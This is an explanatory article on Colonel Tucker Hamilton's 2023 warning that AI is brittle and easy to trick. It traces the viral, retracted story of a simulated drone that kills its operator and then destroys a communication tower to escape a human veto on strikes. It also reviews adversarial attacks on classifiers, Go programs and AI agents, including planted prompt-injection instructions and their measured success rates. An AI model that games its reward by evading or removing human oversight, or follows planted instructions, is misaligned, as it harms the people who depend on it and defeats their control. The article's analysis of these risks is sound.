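# Tucker Hamilton's 2023 warning that AI is brittle, easily tricked and unpredictable

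## What Hamilton said, and where each part of the warning comes from

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, warned a defence conference in London against relying too much on AI. He argued that AI is easy to deceive and finds unexpected ways to reach its goals, and he illustrated this with a story about a drone that kills its own operator. News sites and social media users repeated the story as the result of a real Air Force simulation, until Hamilton explained at the start of June that it was a thought experiment.

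In the published record, Hamilton never calls AI brittle, easily tricked and unpredictable on any one occasion, though the warning now circulates in that form. "Brittle" comes from an interview he gave in 2022. "Easily tricked" has a source in both that interview and the London talk, and "unpredictable" condenses a sentence that two journalists wrote about the talk.

### Hamilton's career

Hamilton came to AI from flight testing. AFCEA NOVA's *Moderator: Col Tucker 'Cinco' Hamilton*, a speaker biography from the northern Virginia chapter of a military communications association, describes his career. He earned a degree in aerospace engineering, flew the F-15C fighter and helped set up the first squadron of MC-12W surveillance aircraft in Afghanistan. After the Air Force's test pilot school, he tested weapons on the F-15, managed all developmental test flying for the F-35 fighter, and then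 commanded the F-35 Integrated Test Force in California, a team of more than 800 people. By 2021 he was running the Department of the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator, a unit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that supplies the Air Force and Space Force with AI technology through a partnership with the university.

In 2022 he took command of the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing drones and autonomous aircraft. He held that command together with the AI test post, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was ...* One of his projects there, VENOM, was to use six F-16 fighters that could fly themselves to help the Air Force develop the technology and the tactics for using it. When Hamilton spoke in London, his job was therefore to find out how such systems behave before pilots have to depend on them.

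He had also argued that people can trust automation too little. While he was at the Accelerator, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he would point sceptics of AI to the F-16's collision-avoidance system, which takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force was slow to adopt it, and Hamilton said this was because "people didn't trust it", not because of the technology.

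### The summit and the surviving account of the talk

The conference was the Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit, which the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body for aviation and space, held at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. AI was one of many topics. In its event notice, *RAeS Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit* (2023), the Society invited military leaders, budget holders and industry to discuss subjects ranging from supply chains to the role of uncrewed combat aircraft.

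Almost everything on record about Hamilton's talk comes from Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, who covered the event for the Royal Aeronautical Society's magazine, AEROSPACE. Their article, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (2023), reports just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates, with the programme split into two parallel tracks. They told readers that it could be no more than a "snapshot". Hamilton's talk takes up four paragraphs near the end.

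The two editors also discussed the summit in a podcast episode that the Royal Aeronautical Society (2023) released on 26 May, but because it comes from the same reporters, it is of limited help in checking their first account. No recording or transcript of the talk appears to be public, and nobody else who was in the room seems to have published an account of it. Hamilton's exact words are therefore available only where Robinson and Bridgewater quote him directly.

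The wording of the remarks, at least, is secure. The Society added a notice to its page on 2 June, after the drone story had spread, but a copy on the reading service Readwise preserves the earlier version. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), an article by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, quotes the words about trickery and over-reliance from the Society's page, and they match the copy. The War Zone reproduced the drone story and the remark on ethics with the same wording.

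### The passage on AI

Robinson and Bridgewater introduced the idea of a rebellious machine before reporting anything Hamilton had said. They headed the passage "AI – is Skynet here already?", after the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. In a photo caption, they asked whether an AI-enabled combat drone could "turn on its creators to accomplish its mission".

The passage itself begins more soberly. The editors wrote that Hamilton gave an insight into the "benefits and hazards" of more autonomous weapon systems. They mentioned that he had helped develop the F-16 collision-avoidance system, which had saved lives but which pilots had resisted because it took control of the aircraft away from them. They added that he was now involved in flight tests of autonomous systems, including robot F-16s able to dogfight. All of this is paraphrase. The caution that follows opens with "However",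 so it qualifies an account of useful automation that Hamilton had helped to build.

The warning is two sentences long. In the first, the editors reported that Hamilton had warned against "relying too much on AI", because people can so easily "trick and deceive" it. The second reads, "It also creates highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal." Neither sentence contains quotation marks in the original. The first attributes its claim to Hamilton, but the second is written as the editors' own statement, and only its position suggests that it reports him. Vice's *AI Controlled Drone Goes Rogue Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* soon put "highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal" in quotation marks as something that "Hamilton said", although it credited the Society's article and podcast for the account.

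In this paraphrase, Hamilton cautioned against relying *too much* on AI, that is, trusting a system further than its tested reliability supports. This is narrower than a general distrust of AI. The editors did not record how much reliance he considered too much, or which systems or tasks he had in mind.

Robinson and Bridgewater then told the drone story twice, first in their own words and then in Hamilton's. In the story, an AI-enabled drone is assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, a mission that air forces call suppression of enemy air defences. A human operator gives the final go or no-go for each strike. The system has learned in training that destroying the missile site is the preferred result, so it treats the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacks the operator.

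Hamilton is quoted as saying, "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat." In his account, the operator sometimes told the drone not to fire on a threat it had correctly identified, but "it got its points by killing that threat", so it lost points when the operator refused. "So what did it do? It killed the operator." The trainers then changed the scoring so that the drone would lose points for killing the operator. The drone found another way around the veto and destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send the order to hold fire. The story describes reinforcement learning, a method of training a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can.

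The editors supplied some of the more dramatic language, including the drone's "higher mission" and the statement that the AI "decided" that the refusals were interfering with it. Hamilton's own words are hardly more restrained, since he described the system as "realising" that the operator was keeping it from earning points. If the transcription is right, he also made the claim that later caused the trouble, that the Air Force had run such a simulation. The editors quote him directly as saying "We were training it in simulation", so the idea did not come from a loose paraphrase. Hamilton later conceded that he "mis-spoke", and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation.

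The drone story illustrates only one of the two reasons for caution. Nobody tricks the drone into misidentifying the missile sites, and the trouble comes from the strategy it adopts after identifying them correctly. The editors recorded no example from Hamilton to support the claim that AI is easy to deceive. The closest example in their article comes from Daniel Clarke of Gallos Technologies and Cranfield University, who told the summit about civilian research into disrupting the machine-learning systems that classify radio signals. Clarke warned that an air force that depended on such a system to detect an enemy's transmissions could find its ability to do so compromised. Hamilton seems to have meant this sort of deception, but Clarke described it in a separate talk.

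The passage ends with Hamilton saying, "You can't have a conversation about artificial intelligence", or about machine learning or autonomy, "if you're not going to talk about ethics and AI". The editors presented this as the lesson of the drone example, which they described as "seemingly plucked from a science fiction thriller". It is unclear from their article whether Hamilton himself drew that lesson from the example or made the remark at some other point in the talk.

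### Where "brittle" comes from

The word "brittle" comes from an interview that Hamilton gave in 2022 to Defence iQ, a publisher and organiser of defence conferences, when he was still director of the AI Accelerator. It does not appear in Robinson and Bridgewater's account of the talk. Defence iQ hosts the interview as *Interview with Director of the Department of the Airforce-Artificial Intelligence*, but readers must fill in a registration form to see more than a short career summary. Defence iQ's promotional page for the interview, *Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton*, describes a conversation about the potential and limitations of AI in defence.

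The key sentences reached a wider public when Vice and The War Zone quoted them in June 2023. "AI is also very brittle," Hamilton had told the interviewer, "i.e., it is easy to trick and/or manipulate." He proposed finding ways to make AI more robust and giving people more insight into "why the software code is making certain decisions". Both outlets also quoted his view that AI is a tool nations must wield "or, if addressed improperly, it will be our downfall".

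Hamilton used "brittle" in an unusually narrow sense. Engineers generally call a system brittle when it works well under familiar conditions but fails abruptly when those conditions change, even slightly. Fog or an unfamiliar type of aircraft could be enough, with no enemy involved. Hamilton used "i.e." to equate the word with being easy to trick, which implies that somebody is doing the tricking. The three-part version of his warning lists "brittle" and "easily tricked" as separate claims, and so attributes to him a broader point about reliability than the quoted sentences contain. He may well have held the broader view, as test pilots tend to, and his call for more robust AI is consistent with it.

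Hamilton's phrase in the 2022 interview, "easy to trick and/or manipulate", is very close to the 2023 London paraphrase, "easy it is to trick and deceive", which suggests that Robinson and Bridgewater were following his wording. The interview also shows that Hamilton was concerned about people deceiving the AI, though a hasty reader could take their sentence to mean that AI easily deceives people. He could easily have said "brittle" in London too, since he was making the same point to a similar audience, but nothing published shows that he did.

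The rest of the warning is less well sourced. The editors' paraphrase is the only source for the advice against over-reliance and the remark about unexpected strategies, because neither appears in the sentences that Vice and The War Zone took from the interview. "Unpredictable" is a fair gloss on the editors' phrase "highly unexpected strategies", but that phrase describes how a system pursues a goal, whereas an unpredictable system might simply behave erratically. The drone in the story consistently pursues points, but in a way that surprises its trainers.

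Readers probably combined the two statements because Vice and The War Zone each ran the 2022 quotation in the same article as the drone story. Both dated the interview correctly, but a reader who remembered the article as a whole would recall a colonel who called AI brittle and easy to trick and then described a drone that turned on its operator.

### What he has said since

In a statement to the Society in June 2023, Hamilton withdrew his account of the simulation but still called the drone's behaviour a "plausible outcome" that the Air Force did not need to run a test to recognise.

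Early in 2024, Airman Magazine, an Air Force publication, released an audio interview with Hamilton. In *At Altitude*, Joseph Eddins introduced it by complaining about popular portrayals of AI, including the machine that turns violently on its creators, but he did not mention the drone story. The accompanying text includes a three-sentence summary that an AI application produced from the recording. According to the summary, Hamilton regards AI as an integral part of the military and society, wants the Air Force to develop it ethically and train its people to use it, and expects rapid advances in language processing and autonomy. The summary contains nothing about trickery or over-reliance, but such a short, machine-made summary is poor evidence that he did not discuss them.

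By 2026 Hamilton had left the Air Force, and he spoke at much greater length on *10 Percent True*, a military aviation podcast. *Cinco Hamilton*, the episode notes by its host, Steve Davies, lists a nearly eight-minute chapter called "Thought Exercise Presentation". The title suggests the London talk, and the next chapter covers how to make sure an AI drone does not hit a bus. Davies also asked him why he had written a book, *Unlocking the Last 20%*, which the notes do not describe. Other chapters cover keeping AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons and the "deskilling" of operators, the worry that pilots will lose their skills as automation does more of the flying.

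## How news coverage treated the warning

The drone story began to spread widely on Thursday 1 June 2023, about a week after the summit, and by the next morning Hamilton had withdrawn the claim that it described a real simulation. His warning about AI got more coverage than the headlines suggest. All five early news reports compared below included some part of it, though often far down the page. The tweet that Full Fact singled out omitted the warning, as did several articles that corrected the story.

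### From the write-up to the correction

Robinson and Bridgewater's write-up probably went online around 26 May, because it links to a podcast episode that the Society released that day. The story went viral after people began posting snippets of the page on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). One such tweet, dated 1 June, appears in Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* (2023). The tweet summarised the drone story in five short sentences, starting with "The Air Force trained an AI drone to destroy SAM sites", and mentioned neither Hamilton nor a simulation. Full Fact found that users had shared it hundreds of times. An attached screenshot from the Society's page did describe a simulation, but anyone who read only the tweet's text could have thought that a real drone had attacked real people.

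Vice published its report that evening, before Hamilton's test wing or the AI Accelerator had answered its request for comment. The report drew tens of thousands of interactions on social media within hours, according to Channel 4's FactCheck (2023).

Vice then changed the article three times and explained each change in a timed note. The notes give no time zone, but the times are probably Eastern because Vice was based in New York. At 8:37 pm on 1 June, the editors put quotation marks around "kills" in the headline and stressed that no one had actually died. At 12:55 am on 2 June, they revised the story and headline because the Air Force had denied running the simulation. At 7:30 am they revised both again, after the Society passed on Hamilton's admission that he had misspoken. The final headline in Motherboard, Vice's technology section, was *USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke' About AI Drone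 Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test*.

Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told the news site Insider on the first day that the simulation had not taken place. Davis included her denial in Insider's article, *An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator in a US ...*, but the headline and opening still treated the simulation as real. The Guardian (2023), in a report dated 1 June, also said the test had happened and quoted the denial only at the very end.

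The Society added its correction on 2 June. Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), which Demarest wrote with Stephen Losey for a group of defence news sites, first appeared later that day, at 15:41 UTC. It opened with the Air Force walking back the comments. By 20:48 UTC, Twitter users were rating a reader-written note that quoted the Society's correction, according to a record in the Birdwatch Archive (2023).

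The original version kept circulating. On 5 June the American fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the story false in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed ...* (Tuquero, 2023), which responded to an Instagram video whose speaker said that the drone "had a mind of its own". A later fact check, Dunya News' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical ...*, described an Instagram post captioned "Where were you when they took over?" that appeared after the clarifications. Some users were still sharing Vice's article under a headline Vice had since replaced.

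### What ten reports kept

The table compares ten reports, a small hand-picked sample. It covers four elements of the summit passage: the advice not to rely too much on AI, the claim that AI is easy to trick and deceive, the "highly unexpected strategies", and Hamilton's remark that nobody can discuss AI without discussing ethics. The first five reports originally appeared before Hamilton's correction and the other five after it. The Fox News text is the original version, which survives in a syndicated copy, DP Tribune's *US military AI drone simulation kills operator before being told it is ...* The last row is a retrospective from June 2023, DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled ...*

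| Report | Over-reliance | Easy to trick and deceive | Unexpected strategies | Ethics remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, by Davis | No | No | Second paragraph, reworded | No |
| Vice, revised text | No | Lower down, from the 2022 interview | Middle | No |
| The Guardian | Middle | Lower down, from the 2022 interview | Opening | Middle |
| Fox News, copy at DP Tribune | Middle | Middle | No | Last line |
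| The War Zone | No | Lower down, from the 2022 interview | No | Middle |
| Defense One | No | No | No | No |
| Air Force Times | No | No | No | No |
| Full Fact | Lower down | Lower down | No | No |
| PolitiFact, by Tuquero | No | No | No | No |
| DefenseScoop | No | No | No | Fourth paragraph |

None of the ten outlets put any of the warning's four elements in a headline. The articles themselves left out only part of the warning, and how much they left out did not depend on the tone of the headline. Fox News ran one of the most lurid headlines of the day, yet its reporter kept the advice about over-reliance, gave deception as the reason for it and ended with the ethics remark. The Guardian included all four elements, although it took the point about trickery from the 2022 interview rather than the London talk.

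Only three of the ten reports include the sentence about "unexpected strategies", even though it leads into the drone story, and all three changed its meaning. Robinson and Bridgewater had written it as a general statement about AI. The Guardian wrote that AI "used" such strategies in the simulated test, and Vice added that they included attacking American personnel and infrastructure. These changes turned a claim about how AI tends to behave into part of the description of one event, so readers who learned that the event had never happened had reason to discard the claim as well.

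Davis wrote that Hamilton had warned that AI "can behave in unpredictable and dangerous ways", and cited the Society's summary, but Robinson and Bridgewater used neither adjective in their passage on Hamilton. The word "unpredictable" in the warning that now circulates may well come from Insider. Davis's sentence remained after the correction, in Insider's rewritten article, which OODA Loop's *Air Force colonel backtracks over his warning about how AI could go ...* excerpted.

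That rewritten headline introduced a new mistake. Hamilton had taken back the claim that the Air Force ran a simulation, but not the warning. In the same statement he said that the example illustrated "real-world challenges". A reader who saw only that he "backtracks over his warning" would have concluded that he no longer believed it.

The three reports with none of the four elements all came after the correction. By then reporters were asking whether the simulation had taken place, and Hamilton's general views on AI had no bearing on the answer. The same is true of the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*. Among the fact-checkers, only Full Fact quoted the sentence on trickery and over-reliance, because it went back to the Society's page to explain where the claim had come from. Aviacionline's *Artificial intelligence USAF official denies that AI controlled drone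 has turned against ...* also covered the denial, but it kept the whole caution by following the write-up almost sentence for sentence.

Most of the early reporters had evidently read Hamilton's warning and used some of it, but his framing was missing from the headlines, the tweet and several of the corrections.

### Why the drone story travelled without the caution

The layout of the write-up partly explains why quotations of the drone story left out the warning. The warning comes at the end of a paragraph that is mostly about Hamilton's career, and the drone story starts a new paragraph with the words "He notes that one simulated test". The programmer Willison (2023) began his quotation there in a blog post on 1 June. The War Zone began its long extract at the same point, as did Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. They need not have objected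 to the warning, since anyone who copied the story from its first sentence would have left it out.

Hamilton's warning was also much harder to quote than the drone story, because the editors paraphrased the warning without an example but gave the story in his own words.

Robinson and Bridgewater had also made the *Terminator* comparison before journalists and social media users did, in their heading about Skynet. The subheading of Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* (2023) adapts a famous speech from the first film, and the article has none of the four elements. In a later feature for the military news site The War Horse, Stratton and Kehrt recalled that social media had been "awash in references to Skynet".

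Public worry about AI was unusually high that week. Technology executives and researchers had just signed a statement that AI posed a "risk of extinction", which both Defense One and Air Force Times mentioned. A few days earlier, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had told the BBC that the military should not have AI at all. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that a year earlier the story might have interested only "a few niche communities". This worry probably explains how far the story spread. It explains less well why coverage dropped Hamilton's advice not to rely too much on AI, because an anxious public should have been just as receptive to that advice from an Air Force officer.

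Reporters also had reasons to doubt the story but published before resolving them. The War Zone pointed out that nobody knew when the test had taken place or in what kind of simulated environment. It asked why the trainers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks outright. These were good questions, but the article otherwise treated the test as real.

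### Conflicting accounts of the mistake

Hamilton and the Air Force agreed that no such simulation had taken place, but they gave different accounts of what had gone wrong. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke", which makes the mistake his. Stefanek said on the first day that Hamilton's comments were "taken out of context" and "meant to be anecdotal", which shifts the blame to the people who reported them. By 2 June she was also calling the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Later that month, an Air Force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service had clarified Hamilton's statement "immediately after inaccurate reporting occurred".

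The printed quotation, "We were training it in simulation", favours Hamilton's account, and nothing in the surrounding text marks the story as hypothetical. Reporters who repeated the story represented the Society's page accurately, but they were wrong to publish a startling claim from a single second-hand source before anyone had confirmed it.

The Air Force's account could still be right if Hamilton told the audience that he was describing a hypothetical and the editors left this out. But then he would have had no reason to say that he misspoke, and the Society would have had its own error to correct. Instead, the Society said in its notice that the slip was "in his presentation". Stefanek's word "anecdotal" also does little to support that account, because an anecdote is usually a story about something that happened, though she presumably meant that the story was an illustration.

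Hamilton said that the thought experiment came from outside the military, but Full Fact could not find out where. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop that it was "an example of DOD taking safety seriously". If Hamilton was right, the Defense Department deserves credit for paying attention to the idea but not for thinking of it.

Some journalists doubted the denial. The War Zone questioned how much the press office at Air Force headquarters would know about an obscure test at Eglin, and Tom's Hardware left open whether the simulation had happened. The War Zone's point was reasonable while Stefanek's statement was the only evidence, but it became much weaker once Hamilton, who ran the testing, said the same thing. Full Fact said it could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run. Channel 4's FactCheck could not either,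 but considered the denial and Hamilton's retraction together strong evidence that this one had never taken place.

### The lost chance to explain military testing

Three specialists with defence backgrounds told DefenseScoop that the Air Force had handled the aftermath badly or could have made better use of it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called it "a lost opportunity". He wanted the Air Force to let Hamilton sit down with 20 defence reporters and explain how the military tests AI. He thought corrections had come quickly but that "the damage was done", because the story had confirmed the fears of people who already distrusted the military's use of AI. He also thought the criticism of Hamilton was unfair, because few insiders understood AI testing as well as Hamilton did.

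Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said one of her first thoughts was "this is why we test". She saw a chance to discuss how such technologies "can go wrong without guardrails" and what engineers do to prevent it, but worried that the affair had instead made it harder for the Pentagon to show it was being cautious. Scharre described Hamilton as a colonel "trying to make a point about AI safety" who had worded it imprecisely. He criticised the Defense Department's habit of raising a "defensive shield" when the public becomes alarmed, and called for more contact between the military and people who worry about the risks of AI.

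The three wanted somewhat different conversations. Shanahan hoped to teach the public "why this is not going to happen in the military", and he trusted the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons to catch any such fault before a system reached the field. Hamilton had called the outcome plausible, so a briefing along Shanahan's lines might have calmed people but would have weakened the warning. Probasco's proposal was much closer to what Hamilton had been trying to do in London. None of the three is quoted on deception or over-reliance, so even an article about the failure to communicate Hamilton's message dealt only with the drone.

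The Air Force did not make Hamilton available to reporters, at least at first. When Defense News asked to speak to him on 1 June, his test wing replied that he was unavailable. DefenseScoop also asked for an interview, and the Air Force sent a statement promising to "look for opportunities to share information" about AI.

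## Brittle and easy to trick: what the claims mean and how they stand

In his 2022 interview, Hamilton treated being brittle and being easy to deceive as one weakness, although they can occur separately. A system is brittle, in the engineers' sense, if a change of conditions is enough to make it fail, even without an enemy. It is easy to deceive if someone can make it err by designing what it sees or reads. Engineers call this an adversarial input.

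### One weakness without the other

An Air Force test in 2021 was a clear case of brittleness without enemy interference. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described it to Defense One, which ran the story as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Engineers first gave an experimental target-recognition program slanted views of one surface-to-surface missile, then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, traced such failures to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others.

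An attacker can trick an AI system even when conditions have hardly changed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Defence and Security*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes how researchers altered an image of a washing machine so that a model classified it as a safe or a loudspeaker. Such alterations are often too subtle for a person to see, and the attacker does not always need access to the model or its training data.

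The difference matters for testing. Brittle failures occur about as often as conditions change, so a tester can estimate their rate by sampling different weather, angles and backgrounds. But an attacker looks for the worst case and uses it repeatedly, so a system that errs once in ten thousand ordinary inputs may err almost every time against someone who has found its weak point.

### Why a trained classifier has both weaknesses

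A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "missile launcher" and "lorry". Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled. The program predicts a category for each example, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the prediction closer to the label. After many thousands of examples, the program depends on whatever features predicted the labels in that collection.

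This procedure doesn't limit the program to features a person would consider relevant. Suppose most photographs of launchers show them on pale concrete from a low angle. The concrete and the angle then predict the label about as well as the launcher's shape does, and the program may come to rely on all three. Engineers usually test it on photographs set aside from the same collection. Most launchers in those photographs also stand on concrete, so the program scores well and the test doesn't reveal the dependence.

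If the launcher moves into a forest, or the camera moves overhead, some of those features disappear and the program fails. Its confidence score may stay high, because the program calculates it from the same features and has no separate way to detect an unfamiliar scene. An enemy can exploit this dependence by hiding the features that count towards "launcher" or adding them to something harmless. Some of these features are pixel patterns that people never notice, so an attacker can change the program's answer without visibly changing the picture.

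### The Marines and the Go program

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) contains the best-known military example. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was developing a system to detect people as part of its Squad X programme, according to Task & Purpose. Engineers spent six days training it with a team of Marines. Business Insider reported that eight Marines then put the system in a traffic circle and tried to reach and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more approached under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another walked up behind fir branches.

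HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* points out that the engineers had trained the system to detect people walking. A somersaulting Marine does not look much like a person walking. Any human sentry would have spotted the box. The Marines deliberately deceived the system, but they succeeded because it was brittle, and they needed no knowledge of its software. Scharre heard this anecdote from a source he calls Phil, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

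The evidence from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, is much stronger. KataGo, the best publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

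The attacking program lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late to prevent their capture. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's strong play against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness.

Repairs helped, but only up to a point. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three of them:

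- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The updated program never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. The final attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender at the same search depth.
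- They built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type was to blame. It lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it.

Defending against a known attack was easy. The first two of the three repairs also made new attacks harder, but none stopped an attacker who could keep adapting. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to defend against after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go because it has fixed rules, few possible moves and a program already far better than people, which should make robustness easy to achieve.

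### Planted instructions in 2025 and 2026

The best current measurements of how easily AI can be tricked come from AI agents, language models that can read emails and web pages, write code and take actions for a user. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. In one test, a marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

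*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. Attacks planted in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Participants eventually got every model to break its rules in every type of task. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to fool.

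Attacks succeeded less often in a later competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fall from 27.1% overstates the improvement, because Dziemian and colleagues counted attempts rather than sessions and usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user. Attackers in the competition could see the whole preceding conversation, which few real attackers could do.

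Testing models against the same attacks gives better evidence of progress. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and 2.0% against the later Opus 5. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In September 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the next releases, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reported a further improvement.

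Progress has been uneven, however, and a single figure can mislead. In February 2026 the technology site VentureBeat compared two results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempted attacks failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and allowing 200 attempts raised the rate to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In May, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's score for resistance to known attacks fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5.

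Planted instructions also remain more effective than direct ones. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6, direct attacks on the Sol version succeeded about 0.05% of the time and planted ones 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

Human contests probably understate the danger. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios it was given from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. A perfect score on the 129 browser scenarios also does not rule out a true failure rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample, and real attackers do not choose at random. Willison (2026), discussing an email assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, agreed that attacks had become much harder but still advised against using such a system where a successful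 attack could do irreversible damage.

Whether AI is easy to trick therefore depends on the date and the setting. "Easy" is too strong for the best agents of late 2026, at least when a casual attacker makes only a few tries. A persistent attacker, particularly one with automated tools, still has a fair chance of tricking many systems.

### Military systems

Public evidence on military AI is thinner and often older. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help identify targets. According to Pentagon figures from a 2024 report, which Air Force Times cited in 2026, Maven recognised about 60% of objects correctly, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. That drop is the kind of failure "brittle" describes, though Maven may have improved since the report.

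Simple deception also works on the battlefield. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the paper that automatic targeting captured fewer than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged", though he considered it effective against targets in the open. Both sides also hide equipment from people, so the camouflage may not have been designed to fool software.

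Language models have brought a different kind of error into planning. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* describes a US Air Force exercise in which AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Maven now also includes Claude, which helps rank targets, so research on planted instructions is relevant to it. No public test appears to show how often such instructions would succeed in Maven.

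The most serious recent failure seems to have resulted from outdated intelligence rather than from brittle or deceived AI. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and former military officials blamed people, not AI. Members of Congress asked whether anyone had checked the target and whether AI had helped select it, but they had not received an official answer when Air Force Times reported on the strike.

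### How much reliance is too much

Hamilton's argument against over-reliance is incomplete, because people are also brittle and easy to deceive. They miss things in fog, and armies have long used decoys against them. AI's weaknesses justify less reliance on it only if a person, or some other method, would do the job better.

Two features of AI failures strengthen the argument. First, one trick can work on many systems. In Dziemian and colleagues' study, the 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. When one human crew falls for a decoy, other crews don't necessarily fall for it too. Second, AI systems can fail without any sign of it. The Air Force's targeting program was mostly wrong while its confidence was 90%, so an operator who used that figure to decide when to step in would not have intervened.

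Too little trust can also do serious harm, as shown by the automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which Hamilton helped to develop. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to check where the aircraft is heading, and pulls it up at the last instant if it is about to hit the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be distracted or may have passed out, as in a case Jackman (2016) describes in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*.

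According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved at least 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The unconscious pilot's rescue was the fourth confirmed save in about two years. If distrust delayed the system, as Hamilton believed, relying too little on automation may have led to the loss of about two aircraft, and probably their pilots, for each year of delay.

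Auto GCAS, though, calculates a flight path and compares it with a stored map, and engineers can work out beforehand what it ought to do. It has one task and intervenes only when a crash is otherwise imminent. Pilots can also override it, as Defence Blog notes. Because it is not a trained classifier, its record cannot show that image recognition or language models deserve the same trust. The record does support Hamilton's use of "too much".

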